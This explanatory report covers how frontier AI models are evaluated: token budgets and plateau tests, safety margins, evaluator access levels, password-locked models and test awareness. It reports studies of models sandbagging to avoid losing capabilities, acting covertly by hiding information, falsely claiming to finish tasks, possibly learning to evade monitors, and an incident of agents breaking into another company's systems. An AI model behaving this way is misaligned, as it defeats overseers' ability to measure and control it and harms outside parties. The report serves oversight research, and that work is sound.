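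*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) used compaction throughout its tests. The smallest context window was 200,000 tokens, and whenever the record passed 130,000 tokens, the software triggered a summary from which the model continued. In a harness without compaction, the run may stop when the window is full, or the software may delete early text that contains a password or a record of what has already failed. This is why GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's simulated networks when the harness had compaction. When a run stops or loses text in this way, raising the token cap would change little, and the tester could mistake a limit of the harness for a limit of the model.

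Summaries can also cause failures. METR (2024) warns in its elicitation guidelines that they may confuse the model or leave out something important, and that what helps on one kind of task may hurt on another. A more specialised harness is not always better either. METR (2026) found that Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI build for their models, did not improve the measured time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5 compared with METR's own general-purpose harnesses.

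A larger budget can help or hurt a model, depending on what information the tester provides. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) includes a case study in which a model had to estimate redshift, a measure astronomers use to work out how far away galaxies are. A score below zero is worse than always guessing the average. Without extra information, a larger budget lowered the mean score from −0.43 to −0.71, apparently because the model continued further with a wrong approach. When the researchers described the interface, a larger budget raised the score from −0.61 to −0.38. When they also supplied the protocol, budget made no difference because every run already matched the reference score. These results come from only one task.

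Small weaknesses in a test setup can also combine to hide much of a model's capability. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) illustrates this with nine features of a test, such as tools and reasoning settings. If each feature preserves 95% of a model's performance and the losses are independent, the test captures 63% of that performance. At 90% each, it captures 39%. These figures are not estimates for any actual test, because real losses are not independent. For example, a good tool can make up for a poor prompt. But readers often can't tell which weaknesses a test had. Gringras and Salahshoor audited academic papers on reasoning models and found that only about 21% of the full texts stated whether reasoning was on or off.

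### Where a modest budget was enough

Larger budgets do not always help. McFadyen and colleagues ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. Each model attempted every task five times under each of two conditions. In the first, the software told the model whether its answer was right or gave it a partial score. In the second, the software only confirmed that it had saved the answer. The model could keep submitting new answers until it ran out of tokens or began to repeat itself.

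The table shows the average gain, in points, from raising the usual published budget to the larger one. Where published budgets vary, the starting point is the highest of them. The last column shows the gain per tenfold increase in budget, because some budgets rose much more than others.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
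| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

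On HealthBench, raising the usual budget of 16,000 tokens per conversation about 600-fold, to 10 million, added about a third of a point, and all six models had stopped improving within that budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program or trying an attack. A model giving medical advice in a test has no patient to examine and cannot find out whether the advice worked.

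TerminalBench's small average gain of 1.3 points is weak evidence that the models had reached their limit at the usual budget, because the budget rose by little more than a third. Per tenfold increase in budget, the gain was nearly as large as on FrontierMath, and all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens.

The type of question does not reliably predict the budget it needs. In both Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, the model answers from its own knowledge, without tools, yet scores on Humanity's Last Exam kept rising well past the usual budget. Some of that gain may be hard to use in practice. The average gain was 15.5 points when models received feedback on whether they were right and 8.3 when they did not. Even the lower figure counts a question as solved if any of the model's answers was correct, and a user may not know which one to believe. This matters less in hacking,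 where success is usually obvious.

### The plateau test

The contrast between HealthBench and TerminalBench suggests a way to judge whether a budget was large enough. The tester plots the score against tokens used and checks whether the score is still rising at the cap. If it has stopped rising, a larger budget of the same kind would probably add little, so the result can stand. If it is still rising, the tester should raise the cap or report the result as a lower bound.

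McFadyen and colleagues turn this into a calculation. If *y*(*B*) is the average score at budget *B*, the rate of improvement at the cap is

*g* = [*y*(cap) − *y*(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2.

The gain in points per tenfold increase in budget is *g*. Growth counts as weak in this test when *g* is below 1, which means the last doubling of the budget added less than 0.3 points, since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3. The test needs no extra runs if the tester has recorded when each success occurred.

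The test needs enough runs to measure such a small change. This study used only 12 FrontierMath problems, with five attempts at each, for a total of 60 runs. One late success raises the average by 1.7 points and *g* by about 5.5, which is enough to make a flat curve count as rising. The test also can't distinguish one lucky late success from a steady trend. A tester with few tasks should look at several doublings as well as the last one.

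A flat curve may have several causes. On "The Last Ones", Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving, apparently because it was stuck, while Mythos Preview stopped at a high score with little left to gain. Both plateaus may reflect the models themselves, but a plateau may also come from a missing tool or a poor summary. Checking why failed runs ended can help separate these cases. On HealthBench, essentially all runs ended because the model kept giving the same answer, so tokens were not the constraint. On TerminalBench, however, about a third of the runs without feedback used up the whole budget.

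Models may also stop before they have used their budget. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, by joelbkr, describes a test that gives models ten hours to improve another AI model. Some models stopped after two to four hours on average, although longer runs tended to score higher. Raising the time limit would not help these models, but an instruction to keep working might.

The plateau test applies only to the way the tester spent the tokens. HealthBench scores stay flat when a model spends more tokens on one long attempt. When McFadyen and colleagues divided 10 million tokens among ten attempts and counted the best answer, the success rate rose from 50% to 78%. The modest test is therefore enough for a claim about a single attempt, but not for a claim about a user who can try ten times and recognise the best answer.

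A model's score may also keep rising at every budget the tester can afford. In a review of ways to measure ability, METR (2026) notes that "score at the plateau" is then undefined. The tester should instead choose a stopping point based on the claim being tested. For a claim about misuse, it could be the most a plausible attacker would spend. For a claim about replacing human work, joelbkr proposes spending at least as much on the model as a person would cost.

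AISI also describes choosing a budget based on the cost per success. This cost is high at small budgets because few attempts succeed, falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens mostly go to attempts that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is sensible for estimating what an attack would cost, but it may be too small for estimating the most a model can do, since a determined attacker may pay more per success.

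### Minimum informative budgets and forecasts

AISI is trying to establish "minimum informative budgets", the smallest budgets that give a useful measure of what a model can do. It checks whether the model's reach, the set of tasks it can solve, has stopped growing as the budget increases. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within reach if the model solves it in at least two separate attempts, which excludes a single lucky success. Reach is useful because the average score can keep rising when a model only becomes more consistent on tasks it could already solve.

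A budget that was ample for GPT-5 may be too small for its successors. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving earlier as the budget grew, while the newer ones generally kept gaining. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that performance eventually levelled off in every release period studied, so a sufficient budget may exist for each generation, but evaluators have to find it again when the models change.

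Full runs are expensive on the hardest tasks, so AISI is also developing ways to forecast high-budget results from cheaper runs. The simplest method is to extend a straight line through scores at small budgets, with tokens on a logarithmic scale. This works only while each doubling of the token budget adds about the same amount to the score. It would fail badly for complete solutions of "The Last Ones", because the completion rate is zero at 1, 5 and 20 million tokens, so the line would predict zero at every larger budget. A forecast based on the number of completed steps would use more information.

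*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) describes a demanding test for forecasts of this kind. The researchers cut off a run after 5% to 20% of its budget and ask a forecaster to predict the best score at later points. They then compare the forecaster's error with the error from assuming that the score will not improve again. Evaluators could require a forecast to be more accurate than this assumption before using it in place of a full run.

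*EarlyEval* (2026) predicts whether a run will succeed while it is still in progress, so that testers can stop early. On three benchmarks, this saved many tokens while largely preserving the models' success rates and rankings. However, the method learns from earlier runs that had their own budgets. If none of those runs succeeded after 20 million tokens, it has no examples from which to recognise a success that late.

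### Safety margins for later improvements

Users may find better tools and prompts after release, so evaluators have proposed adding a safety margin, equal to the improvement they expect, to the measured result before comparing it with the threshold. The low pass mark that Goemans and colleagues propose has a similar effect.

METR (2024) published an example of how this could work. The tester measures the model's time horizon and adjusts it for the improvements that could follow, which depend on the decision being made. A company has to allow for outsiders modifying the model if it publishes the weights, and for the extra training if it plans to train a larger version. METR did not recommend a standard margin, but it suggested as a very cautious rule that a model with a horizon below one hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, even after a fourfold increase in scale.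 GPT-5's horizon of over two hours already put it outside that rule.

METR's elicitation guidelines include part of the margin for hidden capability in the score itself. Testers read the failed runs and look for causes that are easy to fix, such as a refusal, a software bug or a wrong token limit. They either fix the problem and run the task again, or count the run as a success. Failures with no obvious fix, such as a mistake about a difficult technical idea, still count as failures. At the end, the testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model dramatically and that their margin is large enough. Ideally, another team then tries to do better, and the forecast is checked against later measurements. METR called the method a set of informed guesses because it had not yet run a full evaluation this way.

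An early experiment suggested that a small margin might be enough to allow for hidden capability. METR (2024) ran versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 195 tasks. The training OpenAI gave GPT-4 after the initial stage, including training to follow instructions, raised its success rate from 5% to about 30%. When METR then added better tools and prompts and a system that chose the best of eight possible actions at each step, the rate rose to 38%, a gain that could have been due to chance. The models had also stopped improving by 500,000 tokens.

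METR advised against using those results to allow eight points for better tools and nothing for a larger budget. It had tried a limited set of techniques on mostly non-dangerous tasks, and it expected that substantial improvements were still possible.

Two years later, "The Last Ones" needed at least 60 times the budget at which METR's GPT-4 agents had levelled off. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but allowing no margin for extra tokens would clearly have been wrong for newer models. In AISI's hacking tests, a larger budget alone also raised the best models' horizon sevenfold. Falling token prices add to the problem. In AISI's illustration, a model gains about 5.4 points with each doubling of its budget, so if token prices halve after release, an attacker gets those points for the same money.

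Evaluators may need to shrink other margins. McFadyen and colleagues found that, on all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from dividing a budget among separate attempts. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models did worse with ten shorter attempts than with one long one. METR's comparison with Claude Code and Codex also suggests that replacing a sound general harness with a specialised one may add little. A single margin for "better elicitation" hides these differences, so evaluators should estimate the effects of longer runs, repeated attempts and better tools separately.

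Nobody has settled how much effort the margin should cover. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers requiring testers to put in more effort than a likely attacker would, but calls this probably too conservative. Companies have said little about their own methods. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one company's framework at 25% on its explanation of how it allows for later improvements. Under the framework, the company may test more often or change its alert threshold if progress suggests that its "safety buffer" is no longer adequate. To notice that in time, the company would have to test each new generation at large budgets, because a small capped test could miss the gains that made the buffer too small.

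## What can evaluators learn from deeper access that queries alone miss?

A larger token budget lets a model keep working on a task, but it won't help if the model refuses the task or deliberately does it badly. A tester who can only send queries may mistake either for a lack of ability. The tester usually needs deeper access to the model to find out why it failed.

The table lists kinds of access from shallowest to deepest, with a mistake that evaluators can correct using each one. Companies do not always grant access in this order.

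| Access | What the tester can do | Mistaken conclusion it can correct |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | Use the model as customers do, after release | The developer's published results hold for the product on sale |
| Queries before release | Send prompts while the developer can still change the model | The model is ready to launch, because nobody has reported a problem |
| Safeguards-off version | Ask the same questions without refusals or filters | The model doesn't know how to do something, when it only refused |
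| Reasoning traces | Read what the model writes on the way to its answer | A wrong answer shows inability, or a harmless one shows good intentions |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen examples | The model lacks an ability, because no prompt has drawn it out |
| Internals | Read and alter the activity inside the model as it runs | The model didn't notice the test, because it never mentioned it |

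Charnock and colleagues classify access up to and including reasoning traces as black-box, since the tester still sees only text. Fine-tuning the model on the tester's own data is a form of grey-box access, and full access to the model's internals is white-box.

### Refusals, filters and reasoning traces

A tester who has only the public product can check the developer's claims about it, but the product's safeguards may hide what the model can do. Query limits may also leave too few runs for a reliable estimate, and testing after release comes too late to affect the launch.

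Querying a model before release solves the timing problem, but the model may still refuse to answer. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, compared an unreleased model with others on questions about human pathology and molecular biology. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions, but scored higher than the unreleased model on the ones they answered. A model that refuses 90% of a test can't score above 10% overall, even if it could answer every question correctly. Scoring only the answered questions doesn't fully correct for this, because a model may refuse the hardest ones. With a version that has its safeguards turned off, the tester can get answers to every question.

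OpenAI gave both CAISI and AISI two checkpoints of GPT-5.5, one representative of the launch version and one that refused fewer cyber requests. CAISI's experts used both, switching to the less restricted checkpoint when the other refused a request.

A tester may also need to know which safeguard stopped a request, since the model can refuse by itself or a separate classifier can block its answer. In tests of GPT-5.5's biological safeguards, persistent experts could get past the model's own refusals, but a classifier detected the serious cases. OpenAI says the final combination blocked all the severe attacks it had verified. This is evidence about the safety of the whole product, but it doesn't show that the model would refuse without the classifier. A tester who saw only that requests were blocked could easily assume the model had refused them, and wrongly expect it to do so if the classifier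 failed.

Reasoning traces help explain a failure. If a trace shows a model working out the right answer before giving a wrong one, the model has the ability to solve the problem. A trace can also suggest whether a false statement was deliberate or a slip. But a trace is still text the model produces, and it may leave out something that influenced the answer. OpenAI has made traces available to METR and Apollo since GPT-5.

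### The argument against query-only audits

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need more than queries and answers. Testers can try only a tiny share of a model's possible inputs and have to guess which ones matter, so they will probably miss a fault that appears only on unusual inputs, such as a backdoor. Their choice of questions also biases the result, and a developer who knows the questions can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Finally, queries don't let testers study the parts of a system separately, which is the problem described above with the filter and the model.

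With white-box access, testers can calculate how a small change in the input would affect the output, so they can search for faults instead of guessing. They can also look inside the model for knowledge that doesn't show up in its outputs, and train it further to see whether a dormant ability appears. Casper and colleagues also want "outside-the-box" access to the code, training data, documents and internal test results, which help testers choose what to look for and trace a fault to its source. They conclude that audit reports should state what access the auditors had, and that decisions needing closer scrutiny call for deeper access.

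While lobbying the EU in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

The argument that deeper access adds to a tester's methods without removing any is hard to dispute, because someone with full access can still send queries. It is less clear how much more testers find with the added methods, or whether a tester with limited time should use them before trying better prompts.

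### Experiments on hidden abilities

Researchers can't easily measure what a test misses in an ordinary model, because they don't know everything the model can do. They therefore build models with a known hidden ability. A password-locked model, for example, does badly on some subject unless the prompt contains a password. The researchers know how well it does with and without the password, so they can measure how much of that gap a tester closes without using it.

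*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) tests eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Without the password, the models scored close to random guessing. Grafting, which intervenes on the models' internal activity, recovered about as much hidden ability as fine-tuning did.

The researchers also tried grafting on locked models from an earlier study by Hofstätter and colleagues. It recovered 99% of the missing performance in one version of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral and 94% in another, but only 44% in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. A random change to the models' internals recovered almost nothing, so the gains did not come simply from disturbing the lock. These results come from only three repetitions, and the researchers still regard fine-tuning as the most reliable method that changes a model's weights.

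*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports less favourable results for fine-tuning. The researchers hid an ability in two Mistral models, one base model and one trained to follow instructions, using either a password lock or circuit-breaking. They then compared several ways of recovering it. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over five trials for methods that alter the model.

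| Method | Locked, basic | Locked, instruction-trained | Circuit-broken, basic | Circuit-broken, instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best method that changes only the text | 57.8 | 51.4 | 60.8 | 28.1 |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Adding random noise to the weights | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| The researchers' own changes to the weights | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

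Showing the model five worked examples, which a tester can do with ordinary queries, was the best text-only method on both password-locked models. It recovered far more of their hidden capability than fine-tuning did. The last model was the only one on which altering the weights found much more than changing the text. These results don't support the idea that deeper access always reveals more.

These results support having several methods available. Prompting with five worked examples did well against the password lock but reached only 26.8% on the basic circuit-broken model, where another text-only method reached 60.8%. A tester with an unknown model can't tell in advance which method will work. The researchers' own method came within six points of the best figure in every column, so its main advantage was consistency.

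Fine-tuning was also erratic. On the basic locked model, fine-tuning all the weights averaged 28.2%, with a standard deviation of 17.1 points, so two attempts could easily differ by 20 or 30 points. One failed attempt is therefore weak evidence that a model has no hidden abilities. The two studies may disagree about fine-tuning because they used different models, locks or training examples. Until someone compares them directly, evaluators who report that fine-tuning found nothing should say how many attempts they made and whether the same procedure works on a model with a known hidden ability.

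A model that was deliberately locked may also be a poor guide to one that underperforms because of goals it developed itself. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an exercise in which one team built test models and another tried to find those that were underperforming. The researchers warn that further training may restore an ability locked behind a password more easily than one a model withholds because of its own goals. They fine-tuned all the sandbagging models from one model, Llama 3.3 70B. They also tried several promising detection methods only after the exercise, when they already knew which models were sandbagging. With ten test models and one team of searchers, they could not estimate how often such methods would succeed.

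The experiments support Casper and colleagues' view that more methods are needed, but they cover open models much smaller than the leading commercial ones. They show that a hidden ability can go undetected despite some serious attempts to find it, but not how often this happens in models that nobody has deliberately altered.

### When a model recognises the test

Sandbagging and evaluation awareness weaken different conclusions. If a model sandbags, its failures may not show a lack of ability. If a model recognises that its behaviour is being tested, it may behave well because of the test, so the result may not show how it would behave in ordinary use. Awareness doesn't imply sandbagging, since a model can recognise a test and still do its best.

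In the earlier example, a model failed a thorough test that would reveal the ability 90% of the time, which lowered the probability that it had the ability from 20% to about 2.4%. Now suppose that a model with the ability would sandbag on this test half the time. The test would then reveal the ability only 45% of the time, and a failure would lower the probability only to about 12%. Repeating the test may not help, because whatever led the model to sandbag the first time could lead it to do so again.

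#### Apollo's test of GPT-5.5

Apollo tests for sandbagging by giving a model a reason to do badly. For GPT-5.5, it created situations where the model understood that a high score might lead the developer to remove an ability or block the model's release. Apollo then compared the model's answers with those it gave without this incentive. Apollo Research's *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that the earlier GPT-5, under similar pressure, underperformed in some tests to avoid losing capabilities, so that it could better achieve a long-term goal.

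According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 answered every question correctly in two of Apollo's sandbagging tests, with or without an incentive to underperform. In a third, it scored 99.6% despite an incentive to score below 50%. It was the first OpenAI model in Apollo's evaluations that did not sandbag on any of these tasks. But in the third test, the reasoning traces for 52% of samples with the incentive showed moderate or stronger signs that the model recognised a test of its alignment, compared with 0% without the incentive. In some traces, the model identified it as a test for sandbagging or deception.

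The correct answers prove that the model had the ability. They are weaker evidence that it would not sandbag elsewhere, because it may have answered honestly after recognising what the test was for. An evaluator without access to the traces would have seen only the near-perfect scores and might have reported no sign of sandbagging.

Only 0.4% of the answers were wrong, so even if all of those came from the 48% of samples without clear signs of awareness, GPT-5.5 still answered about 99% of that group correctly. It was therefore almost always honest even when it voiced no suspicion. This is reassuring as long as the traces record awareness reliably, which a tester needs deeper access to check.

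A model's awareness of being tested casts less doubt on bad behaviour that a test does find. GPT-5.5 claimed to have finished an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. Overall, Apollo found no evidence that GPT-5.5 posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it used as baselines.

#### Changing what the model thinks about the test

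In a project with OpenAI, Apollo Research edited the reasoning of the model o3 while it worked and measured how often it acted covertly, for example by hiding relevant information from its user. Apollo's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that removing thoughts about being in a test raised the rate from 13.2% to 24.2%, while inserting such thoughts lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. In both cases, o3 acted covertly less often when its reasoning included more of these thoughts, so the awareness itself probably changed its behaviour. A query-only test could not have shown this, because it does not let researchers edit the model's reasoning.

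Traces also miss some of a model's awareness that it is being tested. On Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity and found signs of unspoken awareness in 6.5% of cases, compared with 0.8% in which the model mentioned it. A later Anthropic analysis with a different tool found such signs in 16% of cases where the model said nothing. These tools can make mistakes. One was trained on pairs of contrasting prompts, and it may partly detect features that make a prompt look artificial, whether or not the model has concluded that it is being tested.

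Anthropic then suppressed the internal activity linked to awareness in both Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, and certain kinds of misaligned behaviour increased somewhat. This supports the o3 result without relying on what the model writes.

Rates of spoken awareness are hard to compare across reports. OpenAI reports an overall rate of 22.1% for GPT-5.5, while Forkast, a news site, reports 43% for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint and 16% for its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The two GPT-5.5 figures may come from different checkpoints or sets of tests. Even if the fall to 16% is real, evaluators can't tell from the traces alone whether the newer model recognises fewer tests or just mentions it less often.

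In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) place models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in a simulated AI company to see whether they sabotage safety research. They also measure whether the models can tell such simulations from real use, and whether they tend to do so. If a model can't tell the difference, its good behaviour in the simulation is better evidence of how it would behave in real use.

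### How much access should each release get?

For tests about loss of control, Apollo says evaluators need, at minimum, access to the raw reasoning traces, fine-tuning, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, all relevant tools, and the model's internal activity. It also wants outsiders to have the same kinds of access as the company's own testers, unless the company can show that they don't need it. If Anthropic can suppress a model's awareness during its own tests, an outsider who can't is running a weaker test of the same claim.

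Apollo says evaluators must assume that a model is always aware of being tested and that this awareness materially affects any black-box result. That is a sensible precaution when the claim is that a model won't deceive anyone, but it goes too far for tests of ability, since a model that really completes a task has the ability whether or not it knew about the test. Apollo carries out such evaluations itself, so it has an interest in getting more access, although the o3 figures support its case.

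Charnock and colleagues cover a wider range of risks and propose three levels. Each includes the access from the level before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information and time | Releases it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, checkpoints, safeguards-off versions, reasoning traces, filters that testers can turn off | Basic information, with more detail on safeguards; at least 20 business days | Minor updates, or new models with low systemic risk |
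| AL2 | Fine-tuning, control over how the model picks words, word probabilities, filter responses | Settings used in the product and a detailed account of the developer's tests; at least 20 business days | Models with a significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | Full internals, fine-tuning towards any objective, direct access to filters | Details of training data and full internal test reports; more than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, especially if the decision to deploy depends on the evaluation |

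They also consider AL3 suitable wherever tools that protect the developer's secrets can reliably support it. They believe the levels match the EU code's three standards of appropriate access, and they say AL2 is clearly achievable for the leading companies. Even AL1, the lowest level, requires more access than many outside testers have received. Three working days without a safeguards-off version of the model falls well short of it. Apollo's minimum lies between AL2 and AL3.

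The developer's claim is often a better guide to how much access evaluators need than the size of the change in the model, although basing the levels on size is convenient for a company planning a release. Evaluators may need access to internals even for a minor update if the developer claims that the model behaves the same whether or not it recognises a test. They may need only queries for a large jump in capability if they have already seen the model do the dangerous task and the developer is ready to apply the stronger safeguards. Charnock and colleagues leave the exact conditions for deeper access to future work.

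### Has an outsider looked inside a closed model yet?

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues reported that no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model, meaning one whose weights the developer keeps private. Anthropic's own staff did the work on the internals of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6.

This had begun to change by November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four outside organisations that will work within the company. One of them, Goodfire, specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the announcement saying that Goodfire's researchers will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models during training. This is the closest outsiders have come to a white-box pilot on a closed model, but it is still a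 plan, and its success as an evaluation will depend on what Goodfire publishes.

Its purpose also differs from that of an audit. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve the models, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that nobody has defined the "deep access" Goodfire is supposed to have. The article discloses that the magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI, but it is easy to check whether a definition exists.

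The other arrangements mostly let evaluators see more of the company around the model. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started to receive access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access the model's architecture, so this is probably not full white-box access. At OpenAI, METR will study the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, with access to checkpoints, records of the model's behaviour and the monitors' output.

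Deeper access lets evaluators answer questions they could not answer by testing only the finished model. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development. METR says evaluators need deep access to a company's internal systems to check whether training has only taught models to evade monitoring.

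Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI examining whether training rewards a model for subverting its controls and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. Apollo can publicly explain the limits on its work. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, criticizes those limits, saying that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that their scopes are very narrow. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to staff outside the approved list, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

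### The costs of access, and when queries are enough

Companies have reasons to limit deeper access. Charnock and colleagues explain that word probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and that access to internals makes it easier to reconstruct parts of the model. An evaluator given a version without safeguards could misuse it, and a leaked record of successful attacks would help real attackers. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI worried about evaluators taking secrets to a rival. The parties discussed having company staff watch the evaluators and barring an evaluator from working inside two companies at the same time. The information a company most wants to protect may also be what an outsider needs to judge the risk.

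Deeper access also takes up the time of skilled staff. They have to set up the secure systems, supervise their use and answer questions, often just before a release, when they are busiest. Charnock and colleagues suggest that shared standards would cut the time companies spend negotiating terms, and that a single liaison could coordinate each evaluation. They expect the benefits to outweigh the burdens. Part of their evidence is that companies already submit to outside assessments that no law requires. This shows that some access is worth the burden, but it is weaker evidence about the deepest kinds.

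Black-box access protects the developer's secrets well and can still reveal dangerous abilities before release, so there is a good case for treating it as the minimum for every important model. It is also enough to test some claims, such as the claim that ordinary customers can't get dangerous help from a product. In that case testers have the same access as customers, and a skilled tester with enough time is a fair stand-in for an attacker. AISI's experts took only six hours to develop the attack that got past GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards.

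The same test would not be enough if customers could fine-tune the model or download its weights, since they would then have more access than the tester. Queries alone also cannot settle whether a model behaves well only when it recognises a test.

Casper and colleagues describe a compromise they call de facto white-box access. Evaluators can run any analysis on the model, including fine-tuning it and changing its internals, but the model stays on the developer's servers and they can't copy its parameters. Evaluators could also work on the company's premises or use secure enclaves, which are isolated parts of a computer that keep code and data hidden from the machine's other users. Charnock and colleagues caution that such tools still need to handle large computations more efficiently, and that both parties must be online at the same time to use an enclave.

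RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, has worked with specialists on a matrix that sets out the risks of each type of access to closed models (RUSI, 2026). With an approach like this, a company that refuses to reveal its model's architecture can still offer fine-tuning, for example. Technical barriers can stop evaluators from copying a model, but not from remembering what they learned about how the company built it. To protect that knowledge, companies will still rely on confidentiality agreements and limits on where evaluators may work next.

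## When can an easier stand-in task replace the real test?

When the real test would be dangerous, illegal or too slow, developers test something easier or safer and reason from that to the activity they are worried about. Even a tester with full access to a model's internals can't have it help someone release a pathogen to see what happens. Attacking a real company's network without its permission is a crime, even as a test. The largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, according to an account by one of its authors published by METR (2026). Four new leading models came out during the trial. Developers usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

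### Two ways to reason from a proxy

Some stand-in tasks are steps that the harmful activity requires. If a model can't help with one of these steps, it can't get anyone through the whole activity, so failing the task is evidence against the full capability. Passing is much weaker evidence for the capability, because the model may still be unable to help with the other steps.

Other proxies resemble the harmful activity without being part of it. OpenAI used one with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, to see how a model handles real experiments. They set up a simple laboratory system, and over several rounds of experiments GPT-5 proposed changes to a common procedure for copying DNA. Success on a task like this suggests that the model could improve more dangerous procedures too, but failure may only reflect a difficulty specific to the harmless task.

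A necessary-step test is less informative if attackers can get around the step. Suppose that, with the model's help, 2% of novices can do the step. If the step is necessary, at most 2% can complete the attack. If another 10% could pay someone to do the step for them, the limit rises to 12%, and further testing of the model on that step would not lower it. Experts can also pick the wrong step. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of thinking up a new biological threat, which experts agree is a barrier. A model that is bad at this may still help an attacker in untested ways.

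A resemblance test loses its force if models without the dangerous ability pass as well. Take an evaluator who initially sees a 20% chance that a model has the ability, and a test that 90% of models with the ability would pass. If only 10% of models without it would pass, a pass raises the evaluator's estimate to 69%. If 80% of them would pass, the estimate rises only to 22%, so the test has told the evaluator almost nothing. (These numbers are invented.)

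The same test can support one of these inferences but not the other. A model that can't answer troubleshooting questions about virology probably can't guide a novice through the laboratory work, so a low score is fairly reassuring. A high score shows only that the model can answer the questions, and a more realistic test is needed to show whether its answers would help someone at a laboratory bench.

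### Staged screening

Realistic tests are expensive, so developers try to reserve them for models that cheaper tests can't clear. The Frontier Model Forum describes three types of assessment that fit together this way.

| Assessment | What it does | Result that clears a model | What that conclusion assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative capability | Compares the model with earlier ones, mostly on automated benchmarks | It scores below a model already judged safe, or about the same as one whose safeguards it will share | The benchmarks track the dangerous ability |
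| Bottleneck | Tests for specific abilities that would remove a barrier to severe harm | At least one important barrier remains | The barrier is real and attackers can't avoid it |
| Threat simulation | Runs a large part of the scenario in a safe form, such as novices doing laboratory tasks with and without the model | The model makes little difference | The simulation is realistic and large enough to show an effect |

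Some developers screen models before any testing, skipping these assessments for models trained with less than a set amount of computing power unless they are specialised in something like biological sequence data. For other models, a developer may run part of a benchmark and expand to the full set if the score comes close to a worrying level, a process that takes days. A model that is clearly weaker than one already judged safe needs no further testing.

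If the comparison can't clear the model, specialists look for a remaining barrier. They usually start with automated tests and go on to manual ones and expert review, which takes from a few days to a couple of weeks. The pass mark is often based on how well human experts perform. If novices using the model still do much worse than experts on a key technical task, the developer can argue that the barrier remains. That argument assumes that people well below expert level don't pose an unacceptable risk. When no barrier is left, the developer can simulate the threat or apply precautionary safeguards. Developers don't always follow this order, and the results of a simulation can help them set better pass marks for the easier tests.

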